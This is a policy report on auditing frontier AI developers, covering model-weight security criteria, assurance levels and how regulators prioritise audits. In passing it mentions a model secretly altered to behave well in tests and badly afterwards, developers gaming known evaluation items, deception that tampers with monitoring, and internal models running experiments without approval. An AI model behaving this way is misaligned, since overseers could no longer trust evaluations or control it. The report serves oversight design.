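ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI work. An organisation that follows it must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against 42001, including the competence of their auditors.

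Together these standards could supply much of the governance part of a baseline, such as criteria on who is responsible for a risk assessment and whether anyone follows up on its findings, but much less of the technical part. ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI, including a hospital that buys a scheduling tool, and each organisation sets its own risk criteria. It does not specify how much help with a biological weapon a model may give before its developer must add safeguards, or how difficult the weights must be to steal. A certificate can show that a developer has a process for setting such thresholds, but not that the thresholds are safe. A certifier may also be competent to audit a management system but unable to run a demanding biology or hacking evaluation.

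### Pilots and revisions

An inexpensive way to pilot a criterion is to have two audit teams apply it separately to the same records. If they reach different findings, the wording is probably too loose. Testing it on last quarter's records also shows whether the required evidence exists and how long it takes to collect.

Pilots are especially necessary for AI because there is so little earlier practice to copy. In 2024 Anthropic argued that it was not obvious which standards AI systems should be assessed against, and that the way to find out was to build a prototype testing regime. The California State Assembly's July 2026 analysis of SB 813 quotes this argument. The draft bill at that time would have allowed voluntary pilot programmes to test whether its standards worked.

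Revision has to balance accuracy against stability. NIST reviews its baselines periodically in the light of experience, new laws and new threats, but puts proposed changes through public review so that organisations do not have to adapt to a new list every few months. SB 813 originally called for an annual review of every standard, but this was changed to a "regular" review because a growing collection of standards would have kept the reviewers permanently busy. Each standard would also have carried the dates of its adoption and latest revision, which auditors could have used to tell which version applied to an earlier decision.

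### An example: three criteria for model weights

The seventh topic that the Illinois Act requires a framework to address is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary of the signed Act.

Before writing any criteria, the drafters have to decide what "unreleased" means, because the Illinois General Assembly did not define it. It could cover only models that have not launched, or any weights that the developer has not handed out, including those of a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers. The Act's definition of "deploy" does not settle this, since a company can deploy a model to millions of customers without giving any of them the weights. The wider reading makes more sense for security, because a thief who stole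 the weights could run either kind of model without its safeguards.

The three criteria below use the wider reading. The criteria and their numbers are only illustrations, and no regulator or standards body has issued them. "Covered weights" means any complete set of unreleased weights for a frontier model. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code.

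| Criterion | Evidence | Test | Failure condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps an inventory of every location that holds covered weights, including backups and versions saved during training, and adds new locations within 24 hours. | The inventory, training logs and the results of an automated search of company storage | The auditor traces 60 saved versions from the training logs to the inventory, then searches storage for copies that the inventory omits. | Any copy has been in an unlisted location for more than 24 hours. |
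| Nobody who controls only one employee account can move covered weights out of the protected network. | Permission settings, transfer logs and a record of the attempted theft | For ten working days, testers with an ordinary researcher's account try to remove a dummy file of the same size and format as the weights. | The testers get more than 1 percent of the dummy file out, in one piece or many. |
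| Before company software loads covered weights, it checks them against a fingerprint recorded when training ended. Nobody can change both the weights and the fingerprint. | Fingerprint records, loading logs and lists of permissions | The auditor checks 60 past loads and the permissions, then alters a few numbers in a test copy and tries to load it. | The altered copy loads, a sampled load has no successful check, or one person can change both records. |

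The inventory comes first, and its search starts from storage and training logs, because an auditor cannot test the protection of a copy that nobody knows about. The attempted theft covers "transfer" by both insiders and outsiders, since an intruder with a stolen password has roughly the same access as the employee it belongs to. The fingerprint covers "modification", which is easy to neglect if everyone is thinking about theft. Someone who secretly alters a model could, for example, make it behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

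A pilot would probably expose problems with these versions. Training software might write temporary copies to hundreds of machines, and if a run lasted several days, the developer would fail the inventory criterion unless it listed each machine. The drafters could let the developer register a computing cluster as one location if the same protections apply throughout it. Developers also legitimately change weights through further training, so the third criterion would need a rule for recording a new fingerprint after each authorised change.

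In a tiered baseline, the inventory and the fingerprint check could apply to every frontier developer. The ten-day attack is more expensive and might apply only to developers of the most dangerous models. Passing it would not show that a developer could resist a foreign intelligence service with several accomplices inside the company and a year to prepare.

An Illinois auditor could not fail a developer just for missing these criteria, unless the developer had written them into its framework. If the framework promises only "industry-standard protections", the auditor could still use the three criteria to organise the audit and make recommendations.

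### How deeply to test: the AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can apply the same criterion with very different thoroughness. Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 so that readers would know how much an auditor saw and how much the auditor took on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access and methods | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews. Auditors run their own capability tests and limited attacks. | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
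| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs; computing records, past incidents and interviews across the company. Auditors repeat some of the company's evaluations and check that the model they test is the one in use. | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
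| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and to any process or decision. Auditors monitor systems automatically and review major decisions as they happen. | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and hardware checks. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections. | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

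In the model-weights example, what an auditor can check depends heavily on the level. An AAL-1 auditor works mainly through an API, takes most company statements at face value, and could read the policy on weight storage but not search the storage systems or attempt a theft. An AAL-2 auditor could sample the loading logs and find basic security failures, but might miss a storage system that the company had deliberately hidden. Finding that system would take an audit at AAL-3 or higher.

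A baseline should state the lowest assurance level at which an auditor can test each criterion. Otherwise, a reader could mistake an AAL-1 report that didn't cover weight security for evidence that the weights are secure.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the floor for frontier AI generally because auditors could already work at this level, early pilots had taken place, and outsiders learned more from the results than from a company's assessment of itself. This floor is unusual because they also describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. Adopting it would raise standards for companies that had received no outside check but would require nothing new of the most open ones.

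The proposal recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. One possible definition of this group is any company that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best then available. AAL-2 suits these companies better because the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and examines practices across the company, not just one system. Under the proposal's January 2026 timetable, AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of that year if companies invested in protecting their secrets during audits and auditors standardised their methods. The proposal described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time.

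The general principle is to seek more assurance where a mistaken conclusion would do more harm, or where a company has strong reasons to cut corners. Brundage and colleagues give no formula for this and leave open which developers should eventually need the two highest levels. Their descriptions of what each level can detect are expert judgements that nobody has yet tested, for instance by planting known faults at a company and counting how many each kind of audit finds.

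AAL-1 looks too shallow for an Illinois audit because it supports conclusions about one system, while the auditor must report on the developer's compliance with all of Section 10, including governance and weight security. For at least those two topics, the auditor seems to need something close to AAL-2.

### A minimum tier and an advanced tier

NIST assigns a tier according to how much damage a failure could do, but the July 2026 draft of California's SB 813 would have let a developer earn the higher of two tiers by exceeding the minimum standards. A new state commission would have written the standards for both tiers.

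Under the draft, a minimum compliance standard would have set criteria for meeting state law. Committee amendments described these criteria in terms of how effectively a system operates and how its internal controls are designed and implemented. Under an advanced safety standard, the auditor would have assessed whether a system substantially exceeds the minimum, follows emerging best practice and achieves "demonstrable outcomes" for safety. The auditor would also have considered whether the remaining risk was appropriate given the system's purpose, its likely misuse and the people it could affect.

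In the weights example, the minimum standard might require the developer to follow the storage rules in its published framework. To meet the advanced standard, it might have to show that a skilled team tried to steal a dummy file and failed. A developer with weak rules could meet the minimum standard by following them, but would probably fail the advanced one.

An advanced tier gives careful developers a way to prove that they do more than the law requires, and it lets drafters try out demanding criteria before anyone makes them compulsory. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the draft partly because it would give developers that proof. But TechNet, a trade association, objected that a California definition of "substantially" exceeding compliance would add to a patchwork of state rules, and pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. Two auditors could also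 easily disagree about how far above the minimum counts as "substantially". The drafters seem to have seen this problem, because they added a requirement that advanced standards use "objective and clearly defined criteria".

None of this became law. The final text of SB 813 has no commission and no tiers, and organisations that want a state designation propose their own benchmarks and methods. They must also send the state and the Legislature a yearly summary of their standards and methods. Readers of the summaries will be able to see how the organisations differ, but developers that pass different organisations' assessments will not necessarily have met the same standard.

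### The dispute over fixed criteria

The main arguments for fixed criteria are comparability and fairness. If every developer faces the same weight-theft test, an insurer or a state official can compare the results. Developers know in advance what is required, and a company that fails can check whether its competitor faced the same rule. Fixed criteria also protect auditors, who can point to a published text when a client asks for a more favorable conclusion.

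Fixed criteria may encourage box-ticking. A developer might hold a monthly safety meeting because the criteria require one, even though everyone knows the meeting will not delay a release. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and want auditors to be free to choose their methods and widen the scope when something looks wrong. That freedom makes audits harder to compare. A reasonable compromise is to set criteria that every auditor must test and let auditors add others.

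Gaming is a more serious problem for model evaluations than for most other audit subjects. If a developer knows the exact questions, it can train the model to answer those safely but not similar ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments that prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests. An auditor can keep the test items secret and still be fair if it publishes the criterion and the pass condition, just as a driving examiner can publish the rules of the test without announcing the route.

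Audit criteria also become outdated. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that static standards are inadequate and even harmful, because inconsistent and outdated rules multiply and compete. They point out that ChatGPT went through several underlying models in less than a year and gained the ability to handle images. A model's risks can also grow when the model stays the same. Programs such as AutoGPT connected several copies of a language model to pursue multi-step plans, and nobody had tested the earlier models for this. Similarly, a model that can write code may pose little biological risk until better software for biological design becomes available.

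These examples are persuasive about evaluations of what a model can do, but less so about a rule that nobody may hold the only key to the weights. That rule would have been sensible five years ago and probably will be five years from now. Manheim and colleagues themselves recommend auditing the development process as well as the finished model. They suggest that a developer write down before training what it expects the model to be able to do, and that evaluators compare the prediction with the results. This check would go out of date slowly, because a large surprise would suggest that the company does not understand what it is building, whatever the newest dangerous capability is.

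The most damaging objection to the Illinois approach is that it audits a company mainly against its own promises. A developer with a vague framework can pass, while one with an ambitious framework can fail for missing a commitment that its competitor never made. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress published in June 2026, is stricter. Licensed auditors would assess whether a developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer complied with it. Anthropic made a similar proposal that month, under which an independent evaluator would publish its view of the company's risk report, including any disagreement with the report's main claims. But auditors can't assess whether a framework is "adequate" until somebody writes criteria for the term, and the companies should not be the ones to write them.

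Manheim and colleagues propose a standing AI Audit Standards Board that would develop audit methods and keep updating them, as independent bodies do for accounting and nuclear energy. It would consult developers, auditors, governments and people harmed by AI systems. Brundage and colleagues propose a related body, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its standards would need government approval. With either body, Illinois could keep its annual audit requirement in statute while specialists revised the biology tests every few months.

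A board could lack expertise or be captured by industry. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could have the expertise to set AI standards for medicine, finance, cybersecurity and everything else, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists. That criticism is fair for the commission in the SB 813 draft, but less so for a board that deals only with frontier developers and relies on specialist working groups. The risk of capture is harder to remove. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that it has happened in drug regulation, and a frontier AI board would have to recruit from a small field in which many experts own shares in the companies concerned. A board that revises criteria quickly also gives those companies more frequent chances to weaken them. Public review of proposed changes, as at NIST, would make that harder to do unnoticed,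 but would also slow urgent updates. To avoid this delay, the board could be allowed to tighten a criterion immediately and hold the public review afterwards, but to loosen one only after the review.

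## How regulators decide which audits come first

Auditors cannot finish every test in a baseline each year, so someone has to decide which to do first. Regulators in other industries choose by company size, estimated risk or past failures, or at random, and most combine these methods. Sometimes the order is fixed because one audit depends on the results of another.

Auditors in Illinois have less freedom than most of these regulators do. The state's annual audit must cover every topic, so auditors can choose only which topics get the deeper and more expensive tests.

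### A score for ranking audits

Most of the methods are shortcuts for estimating how much harm an audit would prevent for the time it takes. A simple score makes that estimate explicit:

**Priority = chance of a material failure × cost of that failure × chance that the audit finds it × share then put right ÷ auditor-weeks**

A material failure is one serious enough to affect the audit's conclusion, and an auditor-week is one auditor working for one week. A broken control makes a disaster more likely but does not always cause one, so its expected cost is the harm from the disaster multiplied by the increase in its probability. If the theft of a model's weights would do $10 billion of harm, and a broken storage control makes theft five percentage points more likely, the expected cost of the broken control is 5 percent of $10 billion, or $500 million.

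The table applies the score to three candidate audits. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate audit | Chance of material failure | Cost of failure | Chance audit finds it | Share put right | Auditor-weeks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the incident log against other company records | 40% | $50 million | 90% | 90% | 3 | 5.4 |
| Attempt to steal a dummy file from weight storage | 20% | $500 million | 60% | 80% | 12 | 4.0 |
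| Repeat the developer's biology evaluation | 10% | $1 billion | 50% | 90% | 15 | 3.0 |

The score measures expected harm prevented per auditor-week, in millions of dollars. For the attempted theft, 0.2 × 500 × 0.6 × 0.8 gives $48 million, and dividing by 12 auditor-weeks gives 4.0. The incident log comes first because the check is quick, even though a failure there would do the least harm. A team with 18 auditor-weeks would spend 15 on checking the log and attempting the theft, leaving three, which is too few for the biology evaluation.

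The $1 billion for the biology evaluation comes from a guess that a flawed evaluation adds one percentage point to the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. If the true figure is two points, the cost doubles and the score rises to 6.0. The biology audit then moves from last place to first, and together with the incident log it takes all 18 weeks, leaving auditors no time to attempt the theft that year. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 percent chance of such a catastrophe from a 2 percent chance, so regulators cannot use the score to decide which of the two big audits should come first.

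The incident log fits into the 18 weeks under either guess, so the team can safely start there. Both larger audits would begin with a design test anyway, and a few days spent reading each set of documents might change the estimated chance of failure enough for the team to choose between them.

The score has two weaknesses. It gives low priority to failures that are hard to find, including any that someone is hiding. If auditors have no method for finding a secret copy of the weights, the score for that search is zero, however dangerous the copy is. That may be a good reason not to spend this year's auditor time on the search, but it is also a reason to develop a better method. The score also ignores deterrence. A developer that expects a test may repair the control before the auditors arrive, but if the audit finds no failure, the score gives it no credit for the repair.

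### Size

The simplest way to set priorities is by size, a rough measure of how much harm a failure would do. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit public companies. According to its *2026 Inspection Procedures*, it inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 public companies every year, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three calendar years, with a few exceptions. Only 11 firms were in the annual group at the end of 2020, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021).

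A rule like this is easy to apply and hard to dispute, since anyone can count a firm's clients. But the count doesn't reflect how important the clients are. A firm that audits 90 giant companies may wait three years for an inspection, while a firm that audits 110 tiny ones is inspected every year. The Illinois revenue threshold has a similar flaw, because it exempts a small company even if its model is very capable.

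The PCAOB also differs from an AI auditor in that it inspects other auditors, so its closest equivalent in AI would be the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose. Its two-stage method is easier to transfer to AI. The PCAOB uses a firm's size to decide how often to visit it, then uses other methods to decide which of the firm's audits to examine.

### Estimated risk

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the power grid, and regional bodies check whether grid companies comply. Under NERC's *Compliance Oversight Plan (COP) Report Template*, the regional body assesses each company's inherent risk and its performance. Inherent risk is the harm the company could do to the grid if its safeguards are ignored. The *Compliance Oversight Plan* from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies, lists risk factors such as the company's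 transmission and generation equipment and its load (the demand for electricity). Performance includes internal controls, compliance history, trends in past events and plans for fixing earlier violations.

Together the two judgements set a target interval between checks:

| Inherent risk | Good performance not demonstrated | Good performance demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 1–3 years | 2–4 years |
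| Moderate | 3–5 years | 4–6 years |
| Lower | 5–7 years | 6 years or more |

A good record adds about one year to a company's target interval, while each step down in inherent risk adds about two. A higher-risk company with a good record therefore still has a shorter interval than a moderate-risk company without one. This seems sensible for rare and severe events, because a few years without such an event are weak evidence that a company would prevent one.

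NERC also requires an audit at least every three years for balancing authorities, reliability coordinators and transmission operators, which have central roles in running the grid, whatever their category. The regional bodies may send auditors on site to companies in the three categories with the shortest intervals, but the template lists only off-site audits for the others. They can use spot checks and self-certification in every category.

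A published audit plan may lead companies to neglect whatever is not on it. NERC's template addresses this by stating that companies must comply with every applicable standard at all times and that the plan does not limit what regulators may check. The same two statements would be useful in an audit plan for an AI developer.

NERC also publishes yearly priorities for the whole industry. NERC and the regional bodies drew up the 2026 list from committee reports, analyses of past events and assessments of the grid's reliability, according to NERC's *2026 CMEP IP*. Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP Update* announced a later addition, the risk that grid operators use operating instructions too little or ineffectively. NERC can therefore quickly change what the checks cover without rewriting each company's schedule.

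### Past failures

A regulator can also look where it found problems before. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, audits how hospitals, insurers and their contractors protect medical information under a law known as HIPAA. It audited 207 organisations in 2016 and 2017, and chose the requirements to test from weaknesses found in its 2012 audits and recent enforcement work, according to its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020).

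The office chose audit topics where it expected failures, and it found them. Auditors tested 63 healthcare organisations on two security requirements: analysing the risks to electronic health records and managing those risks. On a five-point scale, 54 organisations received one of the three worst ratings for risk analysis, and 59 did for risk management.

The HIPAA audits by the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) were much too narrow to assess security as a whole. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) found that the audits covered only 8 of the 180 requirements in OCR's audit protocol, and no single audit covered all eight. Only two of the eight concerned security, and both were administrative. Auditors tested none of the physical and technical safeguards that keep intruders out of the systems, so they could have given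 good ratings to a hospital with careful risk documents and almost no protection against hackers.

Choosing what to audit based on past failures tends to reinforce itself. Auditors find failures where they look, those findings decide where they look next, and a requirement that nobody tests never builds up a record of failure. The Office for Civil Rights at least started from a broad base, with comprehensive on-site audits in 2012. But threats change, and the number of reported breaches affecting 500 or more people rose 87 percent between 2016 and 2022, according to the inspector general.

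The office replied that it lacked the money and staff to audit every provision. That is a fair reason to test only a few requirements at each organisation, and the office divided the eight it had chosen among different groups. But it could have added technical safeguards and divided them the same way, so that each was tested in at least some audits.

A more serious problem was that the office did not require the organisations to fix what it found. It identified serious compliance problems at more than 70 of them but opened only three follow-up reviews. The priority score multiplies all its other factors by the share of failures that are fixed, so if that share falls from 80 percent to 8 percent, an audit loses nine-tenths of its value, even if the auditors chose their target perfectly.

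The office argued that organisations could legally pay a penalty instead of correcting a problem, and that demanding prompt repairs might discourage them from joining audits it had designed to be voluntary. The HHS Office of Inspector General answered that paying a penalty does not end the duty to comply. It lists its recommendation on timely correction as closed without implementation on July 15, 2026, and the other three, including one to widen the audits to physical and technical safeguards, as implemented.

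The office started no new audits for several years after 2017, citing a lack of funds. For its 2024–2025 round, it chose to audit 50 organisations on the security provisions most relevant to hacking and ransomware, according to HHS. This choice gives more weight to current threats and less to earlier audit findings.

### Dependency

Some audits cannot usefully start until another has finished. To find contractors to audit, the Office for Civil Rights first asked the 166 healthcare organisations in its sample for lists of the contractors that handled their medical information. It combined the lists and drew 41 contractors at random. A contractor missing from every list could not be selected, so the second group of audits depended on how complete the lists from the first group were.

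An inventory of model weights has the same role at an AI developer. Scoring each audit separately undervalues this kind of preparatory work. Suppose that an inventory check takes two auditor-weeks and prevents no harm by itself, so its score is zero. Suppose also that the attempted theft in the earlier table has a 60 percent chance of finding a failure if the testers know where all the copies are, but only a 30 percent chance if they do not. Without the inventory, the theft test would prevent $24 million of expected harm instead of $48 million. The inventory check therefore adds $24 million, or $12 million per auditor-week, which is more than twice the highest score in the table.

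An operating test also depends on logs that cover the whole period being tested. An auditor can confirm in an hour or so that the developer is keeping them, and a logging mistake could delay the later test by half a year.

### Random selection

When the PCAOB inspects an accounting firm, it selects most of the audits it examines by the risk that the audited company's accounts are materially wrong, according to its *Basics of Inspections*. It also considers economic trends, changes in the company's market value, the partner in charge of the audit and the results of earlier inspections. It selects the remaining audits at random, and the firm cannot influence either selection.

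Two senior PCAOB officials gave different reasons for adding random selection. Board member Jeanette Franzel argued that it would make inspections harder for firms to predict, which might improve their audits, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The chairman, James Doty, asked whether it could help the board judge how widespread deficiencies were (Whitehouse, 2015).

An invented example shows what each method contributes. A developer makes 1,000 copies of its model weights in a year. Fifty look risky, perhaps because someone made them at night, and 10 of those lack approval. Of the other 950, 19 lack approval. An auditor has time to examine 20 copies.

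If all 20 come from the risky group, the auditor can expect to find four failures. A random 20 from all 1,000 would contain fewer than one on average. Targeting is therefore much better at finding failures to fix. But a reader who took the result as the developer's general failure rate would think it was 20 percent, when it is actually 2.9 percent. The PCAOB's *U.S. Triennial Firms Inspection Data* comes with a warning against this mistake, because the selected audits are not a representative sample of a firm's work.

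The targeted auditor also finds only about four of the 29 failures, and cannot find the 19 among the ordinary copies. If employees learn that auditors check only copies made at night, they can skip approval during the day with little risk of being caught, whereas under random selection any copy might be checked.

A random sample also lets the auditor check assumptions about risk. If ordinary copies fail as often as the supposedly risky ones, the auditor should change the definition of risky. The sample has to be fairly large for this to work. Five random copies would have only about a 14 percent chance of including a failure, while 60 would have about an 83 percent chance. With only a few random copies, the audit is less predictable, but the auditor learns very little about the failure rate.

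Regulators can also choose whole organisations at random. The Office for Civil Rights sorted healthcare organisations into categories and drew at random from each. This kept the most common type from dominating the sample. The method is sensible for an industry with thousands of organisations.

### Evidence from workplace inspections

The programmes described so far show how regulators choose what to check first, but provide little evidence on whether the checks prevent harm. The best evidence comes from workplace safety, where some inspectors chose their targets at random.

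*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. The study compared how the two groups changed over time, according to a US Department of Labor review. The inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs, Levine (2012) told Congress. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the ability to stay in business.

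Random selection matters a great deal for this result. If inspectors had chosen the workplaces with the worst recent records, injuries there would probably have fallen even without an inspection, because an unusually bad year is often followed by a more normal one. A simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed that fall to the inspections.

The study is good evidence that inspections can reduce injuries. It does not show that random selection is the best way to use inspectors, since it did not compare random inspections with targeted ones. The same three researchers, Johnson, Levine and Toffel, later studied Site-Specific Targeting, a programme in which the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, inspects the most hazardous workplaces outside construction. These typically have two to four times the average US injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized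 controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, which describes the researchers' large randomised trial of the programme. In their later work on targeting, they concluded that OSHA could have prevented many more injuries with the same number of inspections if it had chosen workplaces differently.

Choosing inspections by injury rate can send inspectors to workplaces where they prevent fewer injuries. In a hypothetical case, one workplace has 30 employees and 12 injuries per 100 employees each year, or about four injuries. Another has 1,000 employees and half that rate, or 60 injuries. A ranking by rate would put the first workplace ahead. But if an inspection prevents 9 percent of injuries at either place, it prevents about one injury every three years at the first and more than five a year at the second. Even a ranking by number of injuries would not account for whether managers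 are likely to fix what the inspector finds.

Regulators should therefore rank audits of AI developers by how much harm each is likely to prevent. That may not be greatest where the record looks worst. The 9 percent figure does not carry over to AI, because workplace injuries are common enough to count, many of their causes are familiar, and an inspector can often see a missing guard on a machine. The most serious failures at an AI developer could be rare, unfamiliar and difficult to observe.

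### Choosing among a few AI developers

Only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator has little reason to choose between them. It could inspect every large developer annually, as the PCAOB does with the largest audit firms, and then choose which systems, decisions and controls to examine at each one.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine audit regimes, including those for aviation safety and nuclear plant cybersecurity. They argue that an industry with few companies can manage with auditors whose capacity is less flexible. Where risks are uncertain and the potential harm to outsiders is high, they would put audit quality ahead of cost and speed. When auditor time is limited, this supports using independent, expert teams with good access, even if they cover less each year. The support is modest because the study describes how existing regimes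 work but does not measure which work best.

Inherent risk is the easiest of the other methods to apply to AI developers, since a regulator can estimate it without a record of failures. Reasonable factors would be how capable a developer's models are in dangerous fields, how many people use them, how much freedom they have on the company's own systems, and how valuable its unreleased weights would be to a thief. These factors affect how deeply to test as well as what to test first. For example, a developer that has just let its internal models run experiments without approval should probably move oversight of those models up the list.

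Past failures are a poor basis for deciding which developers to audit first. Developers' records are short, and a company with many reported incidents may simply be better at noticing them. If auditors test the most open developer hardest, they give the others a reason to report less. NERC gives a good record only modest weight in overseeing the power grid, and that approach seems even more appropriate for AI developers.

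Failures are more useful for choosing what to audit. If an auditor finds that one developer's old backups were open to every researcher, the other developers' auditors should check for the same fault soon. Confidentiality agreements might prevent the first auditor from telling them, but a state agency or an overseer of auditors could publish the fault without naming the company, much as NERC uses its analyses of past events to set priorities for everyone.

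Random selection works well within a developer for large sets of similar items, such as approvals, security alerts or changes to access rights. If there are only three or four major releases a year, random selection is of little use for them because the auditor can examine them all. The PCAOB's rule that the inspected firm cannot influence the selection should also apply, but a private auditor may need to write it into the contract. The developer should hand over the complete log before the auditor draws the sample, and should have no right to replace items in the sample.

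Repeating the California experiment would not work with so few developers. Even an experiment with ten companies, five audited and five not, could not detect a 9 percent fall in rare incidents. An experiment on individual controls is more realistic. Suppose five developers each have 120 criteria, and auditors randomly choose half of the 600 for an early operating test while the rest get only a design test. A year later, the auditors run operating tests on all 600.

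If 10 percent of the first group then fail and 20 percent of the second, the difference of 30 failures against 60 is unlikely to be chance. A 9 percent fall, from 60 failures to about 55, could easily be chance. The real uncertainty would be greater than these counts imply, because one careless manager can cause several controls to fail at the same company. The follow-up tests would be expensive, so auditors might have to start with the criteria that are cheapest to test, such as approvals and access rights. The results would show whether early testing makes developers follow their own controls more reliably, but the cost of each failure in the priority score would still be a guess.

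## How audits are spread over several years

Once a regulator has ranked its audits, it must decide when to carry out those that do not fit into the first year. Some programmes begin with the largest companies, and others with light checks that become stricter later. Auditors may also test the design of controls before their operation, rotate through the criteria over several years, or return when something important changes. The examples below come from privacy, defence contracting, cloud computing and payment cards, and none was designed for a product that changes as often as an AI model.

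### Largest companies first

California is phasing in cybersecurity audits by company size. The audits fall under the state's consumer privacy law. They apply to businesses above a revenue threshold that, in the previous year, handled the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive personal information of at least 50,000 consumers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The first reports fall due in three waves, which Wilson Elser's *California's CCPA New Cybersecurity Audit Rules* sets out:

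| Annual gross revenue | First report due | Year the audit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million in 2026 | April 1, 2028 | 2027 |
| $50 million to $100 million in 2027 | April 1, 2029 | 2028 |
| Under $50 million in 2028 | April 1, 2030 | 2029 |

After the first audit, another follows every year without gaps (DLA Piper, 2025). The staggered schedule spreads the demand for auditors over three years. Although the date for the largest businesses is in 2028, their controls have to work from January 1, 2027, because their first audit covers that whole year.

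As in Illinois, revenue is a poor guide to risk. A dating app with $40 million in revenue that records the sexual orientation of 60,000 Californians has until 2030 to complete its audit, while a much larger retailer that holds mostly shopping histories must be audited first.

The tiers also seem to leave a gap. If a business earned $90 million in 2026 and earns $150 million in 2027, its 2026 revenue is too low for the first tier and its 2027 revenue is too high for the second. As Data Protection Report's *Getting ready for California's new cybersecurity audit requirements* (2026) describes the rules, the general annual duty would apply to this business only after April 1, 2030. The regulator presumably did not mean to give fast-growing companies two extra years, and may read the tiers differently. But AI companies often grow that fast, so a phase-in for them should define the second tier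 as revenue of more than $50 million, with no upper limit.

The businesses may also use their own internal auditors, if those auditors meet independence safeguards. An executive must certify under penalty of perjury that the business completed the audit and did not try to influence the auditor, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *California Adopts Regulations on Cybersecurity Audits*. That should deter overt pressure, but it is less likely to stop an employee from softening a finding unasked.

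Staggering audits by company size would achieve little among frontier developers because there are so few of them. It could help if a legislature later extended audits to the many smaller companies that adapt or deploy their models.

### Self-assessment first, outside assessment later

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, planned to make its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) more rigorous in stages. CMMC checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information. The department created it in 2020, after its inspector general found that contractors did not follow the existing rules consistently.

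GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes three levels of cybersecurity requirements for defence contractors. At Level 1, a company assesses itself every year against 15 requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements and an assessment every three years, which an accredited outside assessor must perform if the information is defence-related. Level 3 adds 24 requirements meant to protect against the most capable intruders, and government staff carry out the assessment. At Levels 2 and 3, the company must also affirm every year that it still complies.

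CMMC self-assessments began on November 10, 2025. Outside assessments at Level 2 were to begin on November 10, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The full programme was to follow in November 2028, according to Purdue MEP's *Understanding the CMMC Phase-In Plan*.

The department suspended the second phase on July 13, 2026, before it had started. Lopez (2026), in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, reported the official view that the change removed costly and time-consuming bureaucracy without weakening the focus on cybersecurity. Under a memo of September 3, contracting officers then had to remove outside assessments from contracts, which made the pause harder to reverse, as Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) explains. In October the department's reform task force outlined short-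 and medium-term steps for the programme (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)). The pause was still in force on November 18, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee.

Cost was the main complaint. The head of a five-person company told the subcommittee that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessment and any repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. He wanted the department to mark sensitive information more precisely so that fewer companies would need the assessment, but he did not ask for easier requirements.

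The programme also had too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, cited experts who thought it needed thousands and had around 100. The department relies on about 200,000 companies. If only 30,000 of them needed an outside assessment every three years, each of the 100 assessors would have to complete about two a week. GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage, and that waivers would not solve the underlying problem.

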